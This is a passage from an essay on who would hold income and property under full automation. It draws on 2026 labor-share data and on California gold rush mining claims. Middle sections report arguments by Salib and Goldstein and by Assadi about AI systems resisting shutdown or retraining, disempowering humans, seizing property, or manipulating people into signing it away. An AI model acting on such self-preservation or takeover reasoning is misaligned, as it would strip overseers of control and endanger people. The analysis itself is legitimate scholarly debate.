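Garry Tan, responding to Patel, argued that open markets work much better than redistribution. Mowshowitz replies that although prices would fall and quality would rise, people without enough capital would still starve once their labor earned nothing. Cheap goods help people with small incomes, so this reply depends on wages falling to almost nothing, which does not happen in Restrepo's model.

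The economist Garett Jones points out that if capital became as abundant and free as air, its share of income would be zero. Mowshowitz answers that if machines were perfect substitutes for workers, free machines would mean free labor too. Both seem to be right, and together they imply that the income would go to the owners of something else, most likely things robots cannot manufacture, above all land and minerals. Firms competing to put their robots to work would bid up the prices of both until landowners had most of the gains.

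Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources' share of income, now 5%, shows few signs of growing and may stay low for a long time. But they think it would presumably rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world. In that case, fortunes in the far future would depend less on who first owned the robots than on who owned the land and how they had acquired it.

Strong competition is not guaranteed either. AI developers benefit from economies of scale in data and computing, and can use their own systems to develop better ones. Barr thinks a few firms might dominate the market, with most of the returns going to their owners, but does not predict this. Barr adds that competition alone would not reduce inequality, but would make consumers and workers more likely to share in the gains.

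### What the forecast takes for granted

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows if all their assumptions hold, including several they do not state. People have to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and invest sensibly in a world where AI outthinks them. Courts or governments also have to respect private property on any scale, including claims to entire galaxies.

The second of these poses the most difficulty for a theory about inequality among people. The highest returns would presumably go to AI systems that someone had instructed to seek them. If such systems could own property, they might gradually acquire most of it, and Kulveit too expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero. If the law barred AI systems from owning anything, Mowshowitz thinks they would have great difficulty trading and operating. A human owner could let an AI system manage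 a fortune without giving up the title, as people already do with trustees and fund managers, but it is unclear how much control the owner would have. Whether human titles would survive at all is a separate question about law and custom.

Mowshowitz worries that great wealth turns into power, but is not troubled by inequality in itself, and would happily accept a thousand times more wealth and an end to aging in a world where other people owned galaxies. Trammell and Patel share the concern about power, which is one reason they want governments to spread the ownership of capital and not only the income from it.

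### What the income figures show so far

US workers' share of income is already at a record low. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year is likely to be the first since records began in 1929 with a share below half. The share was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to a column by Greg Ip cited in Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). It therefore fell 1.8 percentage points in the past year, after falling 6.6 over the previous 45 years.

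A separate official measure gives a similar result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reports the lowest labor share since its series began in 1947. The bureau uses a different definition of the labor share, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 49.6%.

The recent drop is what one would expect if AI were starting to replace workers, but there are other explanations. The decline began long before today's AI. In a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr dated it to 2001, after the share had stayed between 60% and 65% for decades. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of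 national income falls to a new low* (2026) notes that workers have also lost bargaining power since the pandemic, when employers were scrambling to hire.

Tariffs also complicate the figures, because import duties count as part of the income that firms generate, although neither workers nor owners receive them. Higher duties therefore lower labor's measured share. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes taxes on production and imports and finds that labor's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but did not decline between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. This is good evidence against an AI effect up to early 2026, but it does not cover the record lows of the following two quarters.

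In July 2026 Barr reported little evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy, though AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations.

A smaller labor share also need not mean lower pay. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) explains that labor income is the size of the economy multiplied by labor's share. Suppose that without AI, income per person would grow by 2% a year and labor would keep 60% of it. If AI cut labor's share to 50% over ten years, income per person would have to grow by about 3.9% a year for workers to earn as much as they would have without AI. If it cut the share to 30%, growth would have to be about 9.3% a year.

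Recent growth has not done this for American workers. Total pay rose by 2.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Daco described that as flat or slightly falling after inflation. If AI is part of the reason, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most, and Prakken accepts that it could be hidden in national totals.

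## The view that claims can rest on law and custom without labor

People who do no work already own property and receive income. A retired shareholder keeps her dividends, and a disabled person may draw a state benefit for life. The optimistic view of full automation is that nearly everyone could live like this, as long as courts and tax offices kept working.

### Why taxpayers might keep paying

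Trammell and Ho describe how transfers could last without depending on the recipients' work. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organize against him, because their taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. Each of them keeps paying because the same system, funded by everyone else's taxes, would punish him if he stopped.

This explains how transfers could survive, but not why owners would agree to them. The same courts could enforce a rule under which owners paid for police and roads and gave nothing to anyone else. Trammell and Ho also imagine people who own robots, value each other's cooperation, and happen to cooperate only with owners who make a yearly gift to the rest of the population. This arrangement could continue without any government policy, but a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes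 relying on it.

The elderly, the main example offered for this view, are an imperfect precedent because most taxpayers expect to be old one day, whereas few owners of robot factories would expect to end up without capital. People disabled from birth are a closer parallel, though there are far fewer of them to support.

Mutual enforcement also requires that no owner be stronger than all the others together. If ten families owned most of the machines, including the ones the police used, the other taxpayers could not make them pay. Mutual enforcement would therefore be weakest in the highly unequal economy that Trammell and Patel predict.

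Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution would get easier in one respect. Governments now limit taxes on high earners partly to keep them working. If high incomes no longer came from work, that reason would disappear. Heavy taxes on capital might still discourage saving or drive machines abroad.

So far, people have owned the machines and given the orders. It is harder to see how their property claims would survive if AI systems were powerful and had their own aims.

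### A game between people and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are about as capable as people but have different goals from their owners. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer would have good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have good reason to prevent this. Because governments would side with the developer, the system might try to disempower people in general.

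Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other side or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. The payoffs are only illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

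A legal right not to be switched off would not reliably solve the problem. It would help AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it eventually. It might also fail if the payoffs were slightly different. With the numbers above, humans could give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to AIs that obeyed, and the AIs would prefer that to the 1,000 they would get by fighting. If a one-sided attack brought humans only 3,999, no such deal would work, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

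Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over harm done to them. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to sue in. But courts could enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, each side would do best by taking what the other offered and giving nothing back, so they would not trade, and each would get a payoff of 1 in the model. If a court awards damages, a side gets 3 by keeping the deal and only 2 by breaking it.

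An attack can yield 5,000 but can happen only once, while each trade yields 3 and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Mutual attack is still a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, to signal that they intend to trade.

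The result depends more on patience than they suggest. They leave out discounting, the lower value that people place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if each round is worth only a fraction *δ* of the one before, even endless trade has a limited value, and it beats an attack only if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 5000, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta > 0.9994$$

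The two sides can discount the future by about 20% a year if they make a deal every day, but by only 0.06% if they make one deal a year.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

The game also depends on trade having no known last round. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labor became worthless, AIs would do best to seize people's resources once the two sides had traded what they could. They think it could take a long time to reach that point because of comparative advantage. For example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billing. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

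An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly hire people to maintain its servers, although it could do the job better itself. Restrepo's workers keep their wages for much the same reason, since hiring them saves computing power. An AI that was short of energy would have no such reason, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein say that it would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Their trading argument therefore does little for people whom nobody would hire, although it protects those who are worse than machines at everything but still worth hiring.

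Another part of their argument does not depend on labor. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. People could make war worse for AIs by preparing to destroy things that AIs value, such as chip factories.

This is a better argument for peace than for people keeping their property. If AIs had a 95% chance of winning the same war, they could expect to get 76% of resources by fighting, and people could expect 4%. A peaceful settlement that left people with only 5% would be better for both sides than war.

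### Whether taking from one group alarms the rest

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi drops the assumption that AIs want human labor. Assadi argues that people could live entirely on rents and dividends, and that AIs with wages and property of their own would still not take people's property, because doing so would weaken the system that protected the AIs' property too.

Assadi thinks the other 49 US states don't divide up Alaska mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. Alaska's property is worth about $1 trillion even without federal land, and the other states have the votes to change the Constitution and would win a civil war.

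In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi supports this with the Bolsheviks' seizure of factories and land after 1917, when Russian industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot explain all of the decline. Salib and Goldstein cite smaller but less confounded evidence from an experiment in which Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This suggests that a financial stake in stability can change behavior.

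Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, objected that Alaskans produce things and are much like other Americans. He said that AIs that did all the work could decide that only owners who worked could keep their property. Assadi replied that AIs would become obsolete too, and that a system expecting to be replaced by a better model would not want a rule under which owners lost their savings once they were no longer useful.

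The most advanced AIs might not have this fear, but they would have to consider the weaker ones. If weaker AIs did 40% of the work and feared for their property, they might strike or demand higher pay. Filan answered that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models might always suit some repetitive jobs.

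Filan also worried that one AI seizing someone's property could start a chain reaction, since each seizure would give other AIs less reason to hold back. If each of 200 independent AIs had a 0.5% chance of seizing property, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought that AIs might police one another. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

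The argument holds only if there are many AIs that cannot act as one. A single system that could do everything for itself would have no reason to care whether anyone else trusted property law. Assadi considers a rapid takeover by such a system unlikely, and expects different AIs to develop gradually inside companies that also include people. In that setting, even a large difference in ability need not lead the more capable party to take the other's property, just as Amazon does not take the stock of someone selling ice cream on a beach.

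### Conquest and the Tasmanian case

Assadi knows of one case where total expropriation clearly served the stronger side's interests, the British colonization of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. On Assadi's account, rising seas had isolated the island for about 12,000 years, its small population had lost many technologies, and the settlers found no authority to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians and moved the few survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died. Some descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters are alive today.

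Assadi thinks Tasmania differs from the future of AI because the technological gap there was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that the gap between AIs and people would presumably become that large at some point. Assadi answered that by then AIs and people would have shared a property system for a long time.

But Tasmania also casts doubt on the idea that taking property from one group alarms the rest. A settler had little reason to fear for his own farm when Tasmanians lost their land, because he did not expect the government to treat him like a Tasmanian. Prior legal relations do not always protect a group's property either. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and still lost their land.

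Assadi is right that conquerors have often taken less than everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the Mongols dropped a plan to turn China into pasture. However, the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to govern, and the Mongols changed their plan because taxing what the Chinese produced would pay better. These examples suggest that being useful protects conquered people, so they offer less support for Assadi's claim that people would be safe without being useful.

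### Whether law could bind a much stronger party

*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on LessWrong, argues against the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only while someone powerful backs them. AIs might respect one another's property but not people's, much as countries keep treaties with each other because war would be worse. Even an AI that respected people's property rights could persuade them to sign their property away legally.

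Lawmakers could reduce the last danger. Most US states let children cancel contracts, as Salib and Goldstein note, and Americans cannot legally borrow against their Social Security. Similar rules could protect adults who deal with AIs, but they would limit what people could do with their own property, and someone would have to make the AIs obey them.

In a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the survival of property is one possibility among many. Developers currently try to make AI follow a written specification. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite it to gain personal rule would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. If AI kept following such specifications, money and property might survive, partly because rich people would defend them and partly because nobody would have time to replace them.

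Another commenter replied that a whole company might turn its AI against everyone else without having to deceive its shareholders. Alexander's argument also depends on AI doing what its developers intend, and Alexander accepts that nobody would get anything if it doesn't. Assadi's proposal is meant partly for that case.

Salib and Goldstein argue that law has force because judges and police officers rarely depart from it on their own and because changing it takes time and broad agreement. Their argument is a good reason to expect the law to restrain human officials, but not necessarily robot police.

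### Keeping property while losing power

Even if the law held, owners could lose their position, as landed aristocracies did during industrialization. Aristocrats had controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was mainly land. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so aristocrats seemed well placed to own those too. But within a century or two they had become a minor force, in many countries without violence.

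Much of the growth came from new firms, which landowners found hard to judge and which often expanded by reinvesting their own profits. A landowner could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus because he knew what a field would yield. He could not tell what a factory would earn on the same ground, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Such losses compound, so if newcomers take 1% of the old owners' remaining share in each round of investment, that share halves in about 70 rounds, or in about seven if they take 10%.

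In an automated economy, the newcomers could be AIs. Giving them property rights might reduce people's share of all property but make what people still own safer. Like Kulveit, Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually in any case, because they would earn more than people and invest the money.

The aristocrats' decline is a weaker objection to the idea that people could live well without working. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a household whose share fell by 99% would still be ten times as rich. Many descendants of aristocrats also live more comfortably than their ancestors did. The aristocrats could keep their property partly because the industrialists who overtook them also wanted secure property rights. Assadi hopes AIs will behave the same way.

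## Why gold rush miners could claim ground by working it

Landed aristocrats had courts to protect their remaining property as industrialists overtook them. The men who went to California for gold in 1848 had neither land titles nor courts, yet within about two years they were buying and selling claims that their neighbors respected. A miner acquired a claim by being on the ground and working it, and he could lose it within days if he stopped.

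### Mining without a mining law

James Marshall found gold on January 24, 1848, while building a sawmill for John Sutter. Nine days later Mexico made peace with the United States and gave up California. On February 12 the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines and did not replace them. Most of the gold lay on federal land that nobody could legally acquire, so the miners were trespassers until Congress passed a mining law in 1866, as Umbeck explains in *The California Gold Rush* (1977).

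Mason had the right to evict the miners but not the means. A soldier earned $7 a month, while by autumn a miner was making about $20 a day. The number of soldiers in California fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848, partly because Mason discharged some after the war and partly because many deserted to dig. He offered rewards for catching deserters, then threatened to arrest miners for trespassing unless they helped, but neither worked.

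Sutter also failed as a landlord. He had a treaty with local Indians but no American title to the land around the mill. He and Marshall asked miners for up to half their gold, later reduced this to a third, and gave up in the summer of 1848 when a party from Oregon refused to pay.

In some places the first miners had no claims, according to the legal historian Andrea McDowell's chapter in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012). One eyewitness saw a man strike gold while digging a hole for his tent pole, and about forty others immediately started digging around him. But during 1848 a custom emerged that a miner had a right to his hole as long as he left his tools in it. McDowell compares him to a café customer who leaves a coat on a chair. If he stays away too long, someone will move the coat, and they will move it sooner if the café is crowded.

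This is close to the "transient property" that Blackstone imagined people had in the earliest times. Nobody recorded how the custom began. McDowell guesses that miners respected the work that went into a hole, since some holes yielded no gold until they were 12 feet deep.

### What the codes required

By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, and miners were crowding each other. Umbeck quotes a forty-niner's account of a new camp that had no organization until two men's diggings nearly met and they argued about the size of their claims. By then the camp had more than fifty people. Friends of one of the men called an evening meeting, where the miners elected a chairman and made rules for an area three miles long and two miles wide.

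Meetings like this one produced the miners' codes. The earliest codes set claims at between 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 feet, about the size of the holes miners were already digging. Usually a miner could have only one. He had to mark it, often with stakes and a notice. If he left it idle for three, five or more days, depending on the district, anyone without a claim could take it. Miners called this claim jumping, and it was legal under their rules.

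In another chapter of Cole and Ostrom's book, the economists Karen Clay and Gavin Wright count the provisions in 52 codes written from 1850 to 1852.

| Provision | Codes out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Maximum claim size | 52 |
| Limit on the number of claims held by occupation | 47 |
| Work requirement | 42 |
| Sale or transfer allowed | 36 |
| Procedure for marking a claim | 30 |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 24 |
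| Extra claim for a discoverer | 10 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of abandonment | 4 |

A miner could lose his claim by abandoning it. Clay and Wright think the mining codes only supplemented customs that everyone already knew. In practice, miners constantly disputed what counted as work or as a good excuse for not working.

The work requirement also varied widely. *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession* reports that in 1852 the Springfield district required a miner to work one day in three during the season. Rockwell Hill required only one day in sixty that year.

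Miners found ways around the limit on how many claims they could hold. Some companies staked extra claims for members who did not exist. In a one-claim district, an employer could buy a second claim in his hired man's name. The hired man, unlike Locke's servant, could then have declared himself the owner, but according to McDowell this seldom happened, because he preferred a certain $6 a day to the risk of a worthless claim.

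Later records from farther north suggest that the written rules could have very little effect. *Mining Camp Democracy* (Limbaugh 2022) compiles thousands of claims from two gold camps of the early 1860s. In Bannack, Montana, ordinary miners held an average of 3.5 claims each, while the officials who recorded the claims held an average of 21. In Boise Basin, Idaho, the averages were 1.5 and 23. One Montana recorder held claims on 113 veins in a single district and filed others for the territory's governor while the governor was in New York and Washington. Many of the claims were on hard-rock veins, which people often held to sell to investors, so they are weaker evidence about the men who dug surface gold in 1849.

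### Who could not hold a claim

A few codes excluded foreigners outright, including the 1850 code of Gold Mountain in Nevada County. Force did more than the codes to exclude people. Americans drove Indians, Spanish speakers and Chinese miners out of the diggings as groups, and individual Americans stole their claims.

In April 1850 the California legislature also taxed every miner who was not a citizen $20 a month, which was more than three days' pay for a man hired at $6 a day. Newspaper editors objected, as did merchants, who gained from having more miners around. The legislature repealed the tax the next year and brought it back in 1852 at $3 a month.

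Judged by presence and labor alone, Indians would have had some of the best claims in California, because they already lived there and many worked in the mines. Early traders cheated them by weighing their gold against a specially heavy "ounce", but by the autumn of 1848 competition for workers had raised their pay to about $20 a day, as much as white miners were making. Their bargaining power over pay did not get them secure claims, because the armed majority would not recognize those claims.

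### Why the miners chose these rules

Umbeck's explanation starts with crowding. Suppose that when *n* miners are working a gravel bar, each finds 30 − *n* dollars' worth of gold a day, and that each could earn $10 a day elsewhere. If nobody can keep others out, newcomers will arrive until there are 20 miners finding $10 each, and none of them will be better off than if he had stayed away. Their combined gain over working elsewhere is

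$$n(30-n) - 10n = n(20-n)$$

This is zero with 20 miners and peaks at $100 a day with ten. On a poorer bar, where each finds 18 − *n* dollars, the most they could gain is $16 a day, which might not be worth a long argument about boundaries. Umbeck therefore expects people to agree on exclusive rights only once a resource is valuable enough to cover the cost of making and enforcing the agreement.

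The timing of miners' agreements fits the model. Umbeck found many agreements from 1849 that gave one miner a particular piece of ground, but none from 1848, when miners could still easily move upstream. The model does not explain why claims were so small, however, because miners who wanted the largest total gain would have kept more people out.

In a 1981 book that McDowell summarizes, Umbeck argued that the miners' rules divided land the same way fighting would have. A miner could spend an hour digging or fighting for more land, and he would stop fighting when the extra land was worth less than the digging he gave up. Rational miners therefore skipped the fight and wrote rules that gave the same result. The work requirement kept enough men nearby to defend each other's claims.

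Umbeck had already suggested in 1977 that majorities won at miners' meetings because men were about equally able to shoot each other. One account he quotes describes a river bar where men without claims far outnumbered those with them. The majority voted to cut claims to forty feet, and the owners had to accept it.

Critics point out that Americans almost never fought each other over claims, but this is weak evidence against a theory in which people make rules to avoid fighting. McDowell's objection is better. A man who fights with guns risks his life, not just an afternoon's digging, so nobody could have calculated a claim size this way. Clay and Wright add that about two-thirds of the codes Umbeck used date from after the rush. The theory seems better at explaining why Mexicans and Indians lost their claims than why an American's claim was fifteen feet wide.

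Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, give more weight to what the miners already believed. Strangers who need a rule quickly can agree on one that seems obvious to all of them, which economists call a focal point. The miners' focal points included equality, majority rule, first come, first served, and rewards in proportion to work. Newcomers accepted the codes because they thought them fair.

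This explains the meetings well, and miners did talk this way, but it explains the rules less well. As McDowell notes, people back East also thought their property law was fair, and it let an owner buy as much land as he liked and leave it idle. American values do not seem to explain why miners chose one system over the other. The rule that an idle claim lapses also had a precedent in Spanish and Mexican mining law, as a California lawyer pointed out in 1867, and Mexican miners had more experience than most of the Americans.

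Clay and Wright see the mining codes as rules for a race to find rich deposits. Only a few deposits were very rich, and nobody could find them without digging. Most miners worked a claim just long enough to see that it was poor and then moved on, so they cared at least as much about getting the next claim as about keeping the current one. Men without claims could vote at the meetings, and they had no reason to support a code that let the first arrivals keep everything. The most common way to get a claim was to jump one, which meant taking over ground that someone else had claimed.

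Their earlier paper, *Order Without Law?* (2005), concludes that the mining codes dealt as much with the rights of claim jumpers as with those of claim holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. Umbeck's evidence seems to suggest that claims were secure, since miners paid thousands of dollars for good ones and spent heavily on ditches and sluices. But a rule against leaving claims idle wouldn't threaten a buyer who planned to start digging at once, so claims could have been secure for people who worked them and insecure for everyone else.

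McDowell's explanation is that only labor could produce wealth in the early diggings. The gold was close enough to the surface to reach with a shovel, and investors had no equipment that worked better than what miners could build themselves. Heavy machinery was also hard to get into the mountains. Wages rose so high that employers had to pay whatever workers asked. Investors understood this and waited for the surface gold to run out. On this account, miners did not need an egalitarian ideology, because large holdings were not practical.

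Charles McCurdy's *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California* (1976) gives the codes a more active role. It argues that miners limited claims because early prospectors had tried to hold enormous tracts and rent them to others. McDowell agrees that some groups tried this but thinks they would have failed anyway. It is hard to tell from California alone whether the codes or the crowds stopped them.

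### Whether small claims were fair or just efficient

David Schorr, who studied the origins of western water law, mainly in Colorado, argues that miners made their rules largely to keep resources out of capitalists' hands. In *Efficiency and/or Fairness?*, Kanazawa doubts this. A limit on claim size reduces output only if it keeps operations too small for the available tools, and many mining codes let miners combine claims.

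Of 46 mining codes with information on claim size, 22 let miners buy as many claims as they wanted and 13 explicitly let them work together. Only five restricted a miner to one claim without mentioning joint work. Miners needed partners from early on. One man could use a pan, but six to eight commonly worked a rocker, a box they rocked to wash gold out of dirt. In 1851 many miners switched to the long tom, a trough about twelve feet long with running water, which could occupy even more men. The largest claims in the codes grew from 1,200 square feet in 1850 to 10,000 in 1851.

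Kanazawa concludes that miners were unwilling to give up the gains from larger operations for equality. The evidence for 1850 itself fits either view, because the tools were so simple that keeping claims small reduced output only slightly.

Kanazawa also says that work requirements were rare before 1852, which is hard to reconcile with Clay and Wright's count of 42 out of 52. Kanazawa left out codes that dealt only with hard-rock mining, and very few of the rest survive from 1850 and 1851. Kanazawa and McDowell also disagree about the Weaver Creek code, which barred miners from holding more than one claim, even by purchase. Kanazawa treats it as part of a tightening that began in 1852, but McDowell dates it to June 1850. If McDowell is right, some miners were trying to stop others from accumulating claims well before 1852.

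### The same rules in later gold rushes

If American culture produced the claim system, the system should not appear in places that knew nothing about California. McDowell tests this by looking at more recent rushes.

In the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s, claims measured about five by five meters for miners without machinery and ten by ten for those with motor pumps. Whoever discovered the gold could hand out claims and take about 10% of the earnings, but as the crowd grew, the newest arrivals refused to pay, and soon everyone stopped paying. Miners rarely used force to take a claim that someone else was working. The anthropologist David Cleary suggested that if a miner did, laborers would refuse to work for him, stores would deny him credit, and neighbors would not lend him fuel.

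Brazilian law entitled private landowners to 10% of what miners found on their land, but owners usually took only 5% because a lower charge attracted more miners. If an owner tried to reserve a spot without working it, miners might move in anyway.

In Indonesia in 2001, 68,000 people were mining for themselves on mining companies' land and taking out $250 million a year in gold and other minerals. The government had evicted such miners in 1988 with soldiers, night raids and a permanent police presence, but years later they were back. Officials in the new democracy said they did not want demonstrations. Aurora Gold left in January 2001 with a $42 million loss, and the miners then had their own 20-man patrol on the site. McDowell remarks that the 68,000 miners were also voters, so they had political leverage.

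When people found gold near Kwetana in northern Benin in 1993, the government sent police, who took bribes and let the miners carry on. It partly legalized mining in 1999, but the miners ignored the new rules too. A shaft belonged to the person who had started it, but only while he was mining there. Other shaft owners settled disputes, and sometimes asked a later miner who had found a lot of gold to compensate the first one, a compromise Californians never made.

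At Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea, about 8,000 people arrived within five months in 1988, after news of a mining company's discovery leaked. They worked in holes six to ten feet square and took out well over $100 million in gold with shovels and pans. The company had to write off hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of surface gold. As in California, ethnic groups fought. The local miners did not allow white people to dig. When a couple of miners brought in motor pumps, the others made them stop and dig by hand.

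These cases are strong evidence against an explanation based on American values alone. They are weaker evidence for McDowell's explanation, because scholars have studied very few of the past century's hundreds of gold rushes, and those studies did not focus mainly on property rights. McDowell accepts that other outcomes are possible. Gold mining was a royal monopoly in ancient Egypt, and slavery or well-armed gangs might also produce a different system.

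Brazil also had exceptions. In remote areas, a landowner with enough gunmen could seal off a discovery before independent miners arrived. His workers had to sell him their gold, and guards searched them when they left. Cleary found that these were the most violent and unstable diggings in the region. An owner who tried to keep miners out and failed might be killed, and the state sometimes took over the land after complaints.

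### When work was enough to make a claim

Labor became a basis for claims in these rushes because anyone could reach the gold with cheap tools and owners had no better way to get it out. Evicting so many miners would also have cost more than anyone was willing to pay, and the soldiers and police who might have removed them often preferred to dig or take bribes. Even then, a miner could hold a claim only if the neighbors respected it, which is why Americans could hold claims that they denied to Mexicans and Indians.

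None of these scholars writes about AI, but it is reasonable to infer that machines able to dig and stand guard would reverse most of these conditions. An absentee owner would need machines for both tasks to run a site with nobody on it. Digging machines alone would not be enough. The claim system survived when Brazilian miners used motor pumps and crushers, because the machines were fairly cheap and still needed crews. Guard machines alone would make it easier to run a closed site like those in the Amazon, but the owner would still depend on the workers inside. Guard machines would also stay at their posts, unlike Mason's soldiers, who left because gold paid better than the army.

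Neighbors would also lose their means of enforcing a claim. An owner who needed no laborers, credit or borrowed fuel could ignore the kind of boycott that protected Brazilian miners. Votes might still help, as they did in Indonesia, if the government depended on them. People on the ground could try to ban the machines, as the miners did at Mount Kare, but those miners faced only a couple of men with pumps.

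## What happened to small claims when mining needed machinery

Unlike the miners at Mount Kare, who kept machines out, California's miners built their own. By the mid-1860s, corporations owned the richest mines in the American West and paid men to dig. This shift is probably the closest historical precedent for what happens to claims based on labor when production starts to need a lot of capital.

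### From the pan to the deep mine

The pans, rockers and long toms of the early diggings were fairly cheap, and small teams could work them. Sluices, which were long lines of troughs with ridges across the bottom to catch the gold, needed more water and more men to shovel. Hydraulic miners used jets of water to wash hillsides down into the sluices, and they first had to pay for ditches, flumes and hoses.

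These methods followed one another quickly. Kanazawa counted how often each came up in about 1,100 mining stories in a San Francisco newspaper. Sluices spread rapidly in 1852, only a year after long toms did. Hydraulic mining appeared in early 1853 and began to spread rapidly in 1856.

Two other kinds of mining were expensive from the start. River miners built dams and flumes to drain riverbeds. In 1853 several companies spent $3 million to move 25 miles of the Yuba River out of its bed, according to Rawls and Orsi's *A Golden State* (1999). Hard-rock miners dug shafts to follow veins of quartz underground, then crushed the rock to get the metal out.

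The largest hard-rock mines were on the Comstock Lode, a silver and gold deposit found in Nevada in 1859. Libecap's *Government Support of Private Claims to Public Minerals* (1979) reports that the Gould and Curry company spent $1.5 million on a mill there between 1861 and 1864. The mill employed 60 men and could crush 40 tons of ore a day. Nevada's silver miners earned $4 a day, according to Phenomenal World's *Laws of the Land* (2020), so the mill's cost equaled 375,000 days of a miner's wages.

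Meanwhile, average earnings from a day's mining in California fell from about $20 in 1848 to $10 in 1850 and about $3 in the late 1850s. Until about 1850, miners used the word "wages" for whatever a man made in a day, even on his own claim. By 1851 the word had come to mean pay from an employer.

Miners' earnings probably fell mainly because crowds of miners had taken most of the gold that a shovel could reach, rather than because of machines. The most expensive machinery was used to mine gold that a shovel could not reach. A robot that did a miner's existing job more cheaply would compete with him more directly, so earnings might fall faster under full automation than they did in California.

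### From partners to shareholders

At first the miners adapted their own rules to larger operations. The river miners who met at Mormon Island in 1851 set no limit on the length of river that one company could drain.

Many miners pooled their money and labor in joint-stock companies, large partnerships with ownership divided into shares. Members voted on decisions, elected their foreman, and could often work extra when the company was short of cash. Until 1851, most of the money invested in California's mines came from the miners themselves.

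Corporations made it much easier to own a mine without working in it. A shareholder could live anywhere, but had little influence over the company beyond the option to sell the shares. California passed a general law on corporations in April 1850, and mining companies made up three-quarters of the corporations formed there during the decade. One of the first, the Mariposa Mining Company, had $1 million in stock. Its seven founders, none of them working miners, ran the business from San Francisco. By 1851 investors were trading its shares in London and Paris, although the company never solved the technical problems of processing quartz.

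The work requirement also became easier to meet. Under the rules of the Comstock's Gold Hill district, a person could still stake only one claim on a vein. But someone who did $15 worth of work per share of a quartz claim within 90 days could then hold it for eighteen months "as actual property". At $4 a day, that was less than four days' work. In California's early diggings, a miner could lose his claim by leaving it idle for less than a week. An owner could presumably also meet a requirement set in dollars by paying someone else to do the work.

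### How the law grew on the Comstock Lode

Before 1859, about a hundred miners worked the area under spoken agreements. The discovery of the lode raised a miner's daily yield from $5 to $100, and the population reached 20,000 in 1861. Libecap argues that owners wanted more precise and enforceable rights as the ground became more valuable. Written district rules came within about a year, followed by a territorial government in 1861, a state government in 1864 and a federal mining law in 1866.

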